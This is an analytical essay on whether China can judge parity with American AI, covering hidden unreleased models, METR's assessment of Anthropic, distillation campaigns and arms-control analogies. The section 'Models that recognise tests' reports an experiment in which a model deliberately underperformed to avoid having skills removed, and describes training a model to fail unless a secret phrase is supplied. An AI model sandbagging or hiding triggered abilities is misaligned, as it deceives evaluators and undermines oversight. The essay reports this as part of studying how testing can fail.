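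There is some evidence that little capability was hidden early in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four American developers gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. An online summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), states that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. That was two months after the assessment window closed, so models that were secret during the assessment could have been documented by then. "Documented" is also a looser standard than "released", because outsiders could read about Mythos Preview but not use it. Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn without METR saying so.

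### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI in research. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

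METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

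Public models show this acceleration less clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at them could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The increase is well within the margin of error, but the added models make it much harder to explain the acceleration as a single jump.

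The assessment has two shortcomings for a rival trying to judge parity. It estimates a speed, from which the rival can't tell how far Anthropic's best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one. Beijing can also read METR's conclusion but not much of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which include Chinese laboratories.

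An earlier document shows how public and private accounts can differ. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Nothing in the public sentence was false, but it would have led a foreign reader to assume too low a number.

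### Six months without a release

In a simplified hypothetical case, the United States starts 4 points ahead, neither side is hiding anything, and both countries' best models gain one point a month. Every American developer then stops releasing models for six months, while American research continues at its old pace.

| Month | Best Chinese model | Best public American model | Best unreleased American model | Public gap | True gap |
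|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 150 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 148 | 150 | 152 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 154 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 152 | 150 | 156 | −2 | 4 |

The public gap closes smoothly, but the public lag drops suddenly. In month 4 the Chinese model matches an American one that is four months old, so the lag is still four months. Once the Chinese model scores a fraction of a point higher, it outscores every public American model to date, and the measured lag falls to zero.

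In this example, China is still exactly as far behind as it was at the start, so it has not reached parity. But the public scores, and the headline that China had overtaken the United States, would be the same if American laboratories had acted quite differently. If they had really stopped work, their best model would still be at 150 and China would be 2 points ahead. If they had doubled their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic did, they would be at 162 and China would be 10 points behind.

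Beijing could try to find out which case it was in by watching American data centres, but they would be busy whether they were training new models or serving customers. It could look for indirect effects, such as American companies suddenly patching flaws that nobody had reported. It could ask Washington, which would have its own reasons for the answer it gave. Or it could wait for the next American release, which would show roughly what the laboratories had been doing. If a model scoring 156 appeared in month 7, China would know that it had been behind all along. Analysts can also check how big a jump followed each past silence, which helps a little, but that gives a typical *H* for a leader that hasn't changed its habits.

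The example is extreme. American companies compete for customers, and one that held back for half a year would lose many of them to the others. They would probably need a common agreement or a government order to all hold back together. But even if only the company with the best model held it back, for just six weeks, the same problem would arise on a smaller scale.

### What China may withhold

The US government can examine Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, but the Chinese government can test closed American models only through their developers' servers, and can't test unreleased ones at all. Still, the US government can examine only the weights that Chinese developers choose to publish. Chinese companies also have closed models, and they presumably test new models for a while before release, as American companies do. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said the model was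 three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, but a company with a much stronger unreleased model might have said the same.

China's armed forces could be hiding a more specialised model, made by training an open-weight model further on secret material about a rival's networks or weapons. This would need far less compute than training a new frontier model, and it might leave no public trace. A secret Chinese model that led the world in general ability is less likely, because it would need a large share of the country's scarce chips. So the Chinese *H* may be small on a general index but large in one military skill.

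Specialists already face this difficulty with Chinese warships. Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145* that China's newer destroyers look like American ones, and that some Chinese specialists call them "China Aegis", after the American combat system. It is hard to tell in peacetime whether they perform as well, because performance depends on the electronics, which outsiders cannot inspect. Beijing gains prestige from the ships without revealing their technical details.

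If China did have a strong hidden capability, Beijing might conclude that it had caught up with the United States while Washington still believed it was far ahead. The two governments would then enter talks with different ideas of a fair limit, and China could correct the American view only by revealing the capability.

### When states reveal their secrets

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but doesn't tell anyone in time to deter an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem. Some military capabilities work only while they are secret, because a rival that learns about one may find a way to counter it. But a secret capability can't deter or impress a rival.

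In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that two conditions make a state in a long peacetime competition more likely to reveal a secret capability. The first is that the capability can potentially be duplicated, so the state loses less if disclosure ruins it. The second is doubt about whether the rival could respond with countermeasures.

Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. If Washington had boasted about how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, Moscow could have made them quieter or kept them nearer home. If Washington had said nothing, Moscow might have kept believing its submarines were safe. According to Holmes, Soviet submarines did retreat to protected waters as Western tracking improved and their missiles gained range.

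The theory suggests that a leading state would guard some AI secrets more closely than others. It has reason to hide a particular flaw in a rival's software, because the rival could patch the flaw after learning of it. A general ability to find such flaws remains much more useful after disclosure, since the rival still doesn't know which flaws to patch. One would therefore expect American developers and officials to advertise the ability while hiding the flaws and the training methods. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra fits this pattern, as does METR's assessment, in which Anthropic allowed the conclusion to be published but removed much of the evidence.

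A rival that learns about training methods could also copy them. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technology spreading in *Correspondence*, a published exchange about the theory. Copying is probably the larger danger in AI, where a useful idea about training can be worth more to a rival than advance warning of an attack.

Holmes adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing how it works. A new mathematical proof is close to an ideal signal of this kind, because foreign mathematicians can check it without seeing the model that wrote it. The proof shows that some American model can do at least this much.

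A trailing state can't tell whether it has drawn level unless it knows the most its rival can do, and a published achievement establishes only a minimum. Even direct access to a model may not be enough to find the maximum. In June, METR (2026) ran an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities from those tasks. METR (2026) based its assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

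China also has to consider why the US government or an American company would disclose a capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal a capability to provoke its rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand. American companies have reason to exaggerate because they want customers and investors. Releasing a model that anyone can test is the most convincing proof of a capability, but it also lets rivals learn from the model.

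Silence from American AI labs is also hard to interpret. If American officials believed that rivals sign agreements when they reach parity, they might hide part of their lead so that China would think it had caught up and sign. If they agreed with McGuire that China will bargain only from hopeless inferiority, they would display their lead. A Chinese analyst who knew both theories would have trouble telling whether a few months without announcements meant that the Americans were hiding an advance or had none to show.

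### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might do worse on purpose, so inspection would be less conclusive than it seems. In experiments published in December 2024, the British group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and documents showing that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its skills. The model then got far more questions wrong than it otherwise did. That model is now very old, and the set-up was artificial, but the result shows that a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

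An AI model may appear less capable when it is being tested. Missile silos posed no equivalent problem, because the Soviet Union could try to hide a silo but could not make it look smaller whenever a satellite passed over. A state might even cause a model to underperform deliberately, by training it to fail at cyberattacks unless the user supplied a secret phrase. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model on a few good examples, which often restores a suppressed skill. This is another advantage that open weights give Washington. If American companies ever allowed Chinese inspectors to question an unreleased model without giving them its weights, the inspectors would have weaker ways of checking whether the answers understated its abilities.

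Testing is getting harder even when nobody is trying to deceive the testers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models, which evaluators can use as much as they like.

### How long a secret lasts

One possible objection is that hidden capabilities don't matter much, because AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. Employees move between companies, journalists have good sources, and foreign intelligence services are surely trying to find out what the companies have. Before GPT-6.1 Astra was due to come out, the press already knew it had been cancelled. In April, the newly released GPT-5.5 turned out to be almost as good at cyberattacks as the withheld Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on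 CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent.

GPT-5.5 is good evidence that one company's hidden lead can be short. It is much weaker evidence that China can see the true gap closing, because GPT-5.5 is also American. When a second American company releases a model as good as the first company's unreleased one, the American *H* falls and the public gap grows by the same amount. China can then judge the true gap more accurately, but that gap has not narrowed.

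Leaks also tend to reveal that a model exists without revealing how good it is. An engineer who changes jobs can say that the old employer had an impressive model, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want to know whether it was 3 points better or 10. Spies could find out by stealing the model's weights, which Chinese testers could then run. Amodei gave better security for model weights as a main reason for the November delay, which suggests he takes theft seriously. But stealing the leader's best model would also close the gap, at least temporarily, so the state that stole it would have little need to measure the gap first.

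Suppose, more modestly, that every American secret reaches Beijing after three months. Beijing would then have to estimate the leader's progress since. If the leader used to gain one point a month and now moves between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, the range METR allows for Anthropic, it would have gained between 3.9 and 9 points in that time. The delay alone, though short by the standards of most intelligence services, would create an uncertainty of about 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap in the example above.

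A state that obtained a rival's private evidence would still share the rival's uncertainty about what it meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The two organisations disagreed about the threshold even though both had access to the same private report. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

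## Fast following through open weights and distillation

Chinese developers can learn little from a secret American model, but once it goes on sale they can query it as often as they can afford to. They also read American research papers and download American open-weight models. This helps explain how China stays within months of the United States with about a seventh of its compute. It also makes parity harder to judge, because a state that keeps up by copying might fall behind if it lost access to the models it copies. The Soviet missile force did not have this weakness, because finished silos worked whether or not the United States built more.

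### How a follower catches up

Published research is the easiest source of help for followers. A leader has to try many ideas to find one that works, but a follower who reads the paper can skip the failures. Sometimes rivals can learn enough from the product alone. OpenAI kept much of its method for o1 secret in September 2024, but rivals could see from the model's results that long reasoning before an answer was worth pursuing. SemiAnalysis describes a recurring cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out what it did and reproduce it. Ideas also spread from China to America. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) credits DeepSeek with popularising very large open models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, a design that is now standard among leading developers.

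A follower can also start from somebody else's model. An open-weight model is already trained to handle language and recall many facts, so adding a new skill takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 on R1's reasoning. But the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models, so open weights alone can't take a follower to the frontier.

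Distillation partly gets round this, because it needs only a model's answers. A developer writes thousands of prompts that exercise a skill it wants its own model to learn, such as fixing software. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and throws out the answers that fail some check. It then adjusts the parameters of its own model, called the student, so that it is more likely to produce the remaining answers.

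AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

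The teacher model can also generate practice tasks or score the student model's attempts. The student then learns by reinforcement, in which training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded the first point in an April memo accusing China of extracting American technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A student model learns most about the questions put to the teacher model and nothing directly from answers the teacher refuses to give, which is consistent with Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks.

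### What American developers alleged

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

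By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent. Volume seems a poor guide to benefit, because when China Daily listed the Chinese companies near the top of the rankings in October, it named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai but not MiniMax. (Anthropic could count only what it detected, and only on its own models.)

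Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives that month. In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

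The NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added StepFun and Z.ai to the companies already accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. According to Caixin Global, the advisory also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

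Billions of tokens is a small amount of training data by industry standards. Luong reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so 36 billion tokens from American models would be a thousandth of that. If distillation really is the core of the Chinese strategy, it must be because of the quality of the American models' answers, which developers can use late in training to teach particular skills.

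There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Chinese researchers describe doing it in their own papers, though these cover small projects and mostly older models. The evidence that it happens on an industrial scale and involves fraud is specific, but it is in American companies' private records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it cites distillation when it calls for tighter export controls, as Seth reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

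How much distillation contributes to Chinese progress is much less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can explain how good Kimi K3 is. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI is among those alleging distillation.

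The dates give Ball some support. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, Fable 5 came out around early June, and Kimi K3 was near the top of the rankings in July. If Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, it had less than two months to do so, and the answers probably affected no more than the final stages of training.

### Replies and countermeasures

None of the six companies answered questions about the advisory from The Next Web or other reporters, but China's commerce ministry responded to it. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique, says that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, objects that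 the advisory gave no evidence.

Some American companies also defend the technique. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate. It objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's defence does not address. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

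The American response has been partly technical. Anthropic built detectors for suspicious patterns, tightened checks on new accounts and shared what it learned with other companies. A commentary from Fudan University notes that American developers also work together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It describes the whole campaign as technology control prompted by unease about China's open models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in April that would list foreign companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions on them.

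The September advisory also suggested that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web warns that customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never know. The practice could also mislead Beijing about how capable American models are. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model sends it thousands of similar questions, which looks a lot like distillation, and deliberately poor answers would make the model seem weaker than it was.

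By November the countermeasures seemed to be having some effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but delayed it. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter blames the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and says new American limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship has also stalled.

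### Why pure imitation never draws level

A very simple model shows what a follower can and cannot achieve by copying. Let *L*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and *F*(*t*) the follower's. If the follower does nothing except reproduce what the leader had τ months earlier, then

*F*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − τ).

The lag is τ by definition. If the leader gains *g* points a month, the gap is

*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t* − τ) = *g*τ.

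If the leader improves at a rate *g* of one point a month, cutting the copying delay τ from eight months to two reduces the gap from eight points to two. Faster copying can make the gap arbitrarily small, but it stays above zero as long as the leader keeps improving and copying takes any time. If the leader doubles its pace and the copying delay stays the same, the gap doubles.

SemiAnalysis finds that τ has been shrinking. For each of its eras, it measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, and Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis thinks this lag halves with each era. If it kept halving, it would fall to 2.4 months, then 1.2, then 0.6, but would never reach zero. DeepSeek was still behind the United States when it matched o1-preview in May 2025, because OpenAI and Google had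 released better models by then.

The leader also controls part of τ, because it decides when to release a model and distillers can't start copying it until then. They can start within a day of release, as MiniMax allegedly did. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so even a follower able to copy a released model overnight would have been about seven months behind OpenAI's best model.

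In this model, the follower catches up only if the leader stops improving, and it does so τ months later. It can't then go further, because there is nothing more to copy.

### If all access ended tomorrow

No real country only imitates, so the useful question is how close China's AI would be to America's without American help. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on Chinese compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models to do research.

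If Chinese developers lost all access to American models, chips and research tomorrow, their existing models would not get worse, because they would still have the weights. They would also keep the papers they had read, the open models they had downloaded and the answers they had collected from American models. But they would lose help with building their next model.

The effect therefore depends on how fast China could advance alone. If the follower gains *h* points a month unaided, then *T* months after the cut-off its lag is

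τ + (1 − *h*/*g*)*T*.

Here are four imaginary followers, each four months behind on the day access ends:

| Unaided pace, compared with the leader's | Lag at the cut-off | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Half as fast | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Equally fast | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| A quarter faster | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |

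On the day of the cut-off, the four would have the same score on every benchmark. Even the six-month figures could mislead, because a follower that had saved many answers from American models could keep training on them for a while.

Forecasts for China mostly resemble the second row. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If the lag grew from four months to nine in a year, Chinese developers would be advancing at seven-twelfths of the American pace. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before, its models would improve at half the old rate or less.

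These forecasts also suggest that a cut-off would slow China considerably but not stop it. No forecaster expects the outcome in the first row. But the forecasts combine the loss of answers from American models with the loss of American chips, and the two have different remedies. China could eventually make its own chips, whereas a developer that had relied on better models for its training data would have to learn to produce that data itself.

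The delay at Z.ai is weak evidence about either. The reports of it come from anonymous sources, and companies that do not need to distil other companies' models also miss release dates, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 23 November Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is right, Z.ai responded to scarcity partly through its own engineering.

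### Signs of independent ability

Chinese models sometimes come first, which would not happen if their developers only imitated others. In July, according to Axios, Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the part of programming that users see. It also beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite of coding, research and office tasks, although the firm's analysts still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

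A follower that ranks first must have added something, but it may still depend on its teacher models. The advisory alleges that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model. A student model that learned coding from one teacher and research from another could beat both on a test of both skills, but it would then need new teachers to stay ahead.

China's lead in open-weight models is broader. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. In February, developers based 70 per cent of new adapted versions on Chinese models. These figures measure popularity. About three-quarters of all downloads counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far too small to compete at the frontier.

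Lambert and Brand's comparison of quality is more relevant. On Arena, the best Chinese open model has been ahead of the best American one since December 2024. The leading American companies keep most of their best models closed, so this is a lead over weaker American models. Still, American developers of open models have easier access to chips and can also distil, as Meta openly did for its Muse Glimmer model in August. If copying were enough, they should have done at least as well as the Chinese. They may have tried less hard or been more careful about terms of service, but skill in Chinese laboratories is the more natural explanation for a lead that has lasted over a year.

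American companies also build on Chinese models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 start-ups urged the US government not to cut off their access. SemiAnalysis finds that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Price is a large part of the appeal. Luong reports that in January Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 and matched its score on Artificial Analysis's index.

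This makes the United States somewhat dependent on China too, but less so. A start-up that lost access to Chinese models would have to pay more or use a weaker open model, but the most advanced American models would hardly be affected. Start-ups could also keep any weights they had already downloaded.

### What Chinese experts think is missing

Chinese specialists disagree about how close their country is to the frontier, partly because they are judging different things. Zhang Yaqin estimates that the current quality of Chinese models is two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. He also thinks China is finding its own path in efficiency, open-source development and industrial uses.

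Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still has to catch up in advanced chips, fundamental AI architecture and the wider technology ecosystem. He said it needs more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches. Yu Xiaohui also considers China behind in original innovation. He adds that domestic chips often use incompatible software, so developers spend time adapting their models to each chip.

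Zhang and Tang could both be right, because a country that is three months behind with help can be much further behind without it. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also warned in their paper that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Whether borrowed closeness could count

One argument for counting copied capability towards parity is that its origin doesn't matter. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had obtained, but it still counted as part of the Soviet arsenal. By the 1960s, however, the Soviet Union could design and build new weapons without American help. The comparison therefore supports counting Chinese models that began as copies, provided that Chinese developers can now make the next ones on their own.

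If the United States and China agreed to freeze their best models and both complied, the American level would stop rising and China would catch up by imitation. Depending on American models would not hurt China while the freeze lasted. But if the treaty collapsed, the United States could cut off access and resume development on the same day. China would be level at that moment and might fall behind every month afterwards. A cautious Chinese government would therefore count only the parity it could maintain without American models, or insist on continued access as part of the deal.

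Washington would also discount a gap that China had narrowed through distillation. An American official who believes that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development will read a tied score as a lead that the United States could restore by enforcing its own rules, while a Chinese official who considers distillation normal practice will read it as parity. They could accept the same number and still disagree about who was ahead, much as Kissinger and Van Cleave did in 1972.

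Beijing could learn how fast Chinese labs can progress without American help if the United States cut off that help, which it is now partly doing. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind in late 2027, after a year of better safeguards against distillation and scarcer chips, Chinese leaders will have good evidence that they can stay that close without American help, though not that they have caught up. That would complicate McGuire's plan to tighten controls until China feels weak enough to bargain.

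## What a lead of months amounts to

Even if China could stay a few months behind the United States without American help, its government would still have to decide whether that gap mattered. The importance of a few months' lead depends on how much progress the leader makes in that time, and American developers now seem to be making more progress per month than they used to.

### From months to points

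The formula for a pure imitator also converts any other follower's lag into a gap, as long as the leader improves steadily:

gap = lag × rate of progress.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which at that pace is a gap of about 8 points (7/12 × 14). That is roughly the difference between Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and GPT-5, from that August. If American progress ran twice as fast, as METR thinks it now does at Anthropic, the same seven-month lag would be a gap of about 16 points.

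A lag responds slowly to such a change. In the table below, American developers double their pace in month 0, while Chinese developers continue at the old 14 points a year.

| Months since the American speed-up | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 16 | 7 |
| 12 | 22 | 9.5 |

The lag stays the same for seven months because Chinese models are still passing levels that American models reached before the speed-up, and passing them at the same speed. The gap in capability doubles during that time, but a Chinese official who followed only the lag would miss the change.

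Converting between months and points is rough even when the average pace is steady, because scores jump when developers release new models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Over the next 102 days, the best American score rose by a third of a point. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. Nearly all of the rise over the whole period came on that one day, although the total matches the trend of 14 points a year almost exactly.

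The best Chinese model at the time was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the Chinese lag was about seven months on both 17 and 18 November. The formula gives a gap of 8 points for both days, but the actual gap was 5 points on the first day and almost 9 on the second. Epoch's plausible range for Qwen3-Max ran from 140 to 153, a spread equal to nearly a year of progress at the trend rate. The formula is useful for estimating what a typical lag is worth, but it can be badly wrong on any particular date.

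### Thirty months of talks

The first strategic arms talks took about 30 months from opening to signature. At 14 points a year, the best AI score would rise by 35 points in that time, more than four times the seven-month gap. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro, released 32 months later, are only 28 points apart. Even during a negotiation as quick as the one over cruisers, which ended a year after Gibson's speech, the best score would rise by 14 points.

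A finding of parity can remain true as the frontier moves, since two states that start level and both gain 35 points finish level. But their rates of progress would have to match very closely. If "level" means within two points after 30 months, their rates could differ by at most 0.8 points a year, about 6 per cent of the current trend. Nobody can measure a country's pace that precisely. Even METR's range for Anthropic alone, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, is far wider.

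The gap has varied widely. Epoch's estimates of the Chinese lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, or about 5 to 16 points at the current trend. If China had declared parity and opened talks in February 2025, when its best model nearly tied on Arena, it would have been well behind again before the talks were half over.

The nuclear balance also changed during the SALT talks, but in favour of the Soviet Union, which had been behind. Soviet leaders began the talks with rough parity in launchers and could expect to have a lead by the time they signed.

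Even if a finding of parity is out of date by the time a treaty is signed, it shows that the trailing state can catch up, and it may help leaders persuade colleagues who fear bargaining from weakness to open talks. But the argument for waiting for parity concerns the balance that a treaty would freeze, and an old finding is poor evidence of that balance. The two sides could keep the finding current by halting development while they negotiate, but a cautious trailing state would then have to accept a freeze before it had agreed any terms.

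Diplomacy may also fail to speed up along with AI, because human thought and official schedules would not accelerate to match. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a 30-month negotiation would span 25 years' worth of change. It would be as if the SALT talks, which opened in 1969, had ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

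### Whether a short lead can last

Some writers think a lead of months is worth very little because rivals catch up so fast. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this case against Americans who want to drop safety rules to stay ahead of China. Abiri argues that sacrificing safety for speed makes strategic sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting advantage.

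His evidence includes a sharp fall in the American lead during 2024, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. He attributes the fall partly to the price of running models, which dropped 280-fold in about two years. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move, and 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. Developers released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023 openly. He thinks export controls have done little to stop any of this, and they pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods.

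The test scores are the weakest part of Abiri's case, since gaps that close on old benchmarks tend to reopen on harder ones. The claim that no single American advance stays exclusive for long is stronger. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. American companies kept producing new advances, so the country's lead has lasted much longer than any one advance stayed exclusive.

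On the opposing view, a lead of that kind could become decisive once AI does most of the research. The main premise comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year because it depends on people, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's share is comparable to the human one, the combined effort should start growing at roughly AI's rate. The first state to reach this stage would have the better automated researchers and could use them to build better ones still. If research then moved ten times as fast as before, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

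Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument about compute. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI models that help with research speed up this cycle. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, a conclusion that helps its campaign for tighter export controls.

Its example of Mythos Preview is still persuasive, and it does not depend on runaway progress. With early access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to exploit unpatched flaws. A few months can matter a lot when only one side can find the flaws, although the advantage shrinks as defenders catch up.

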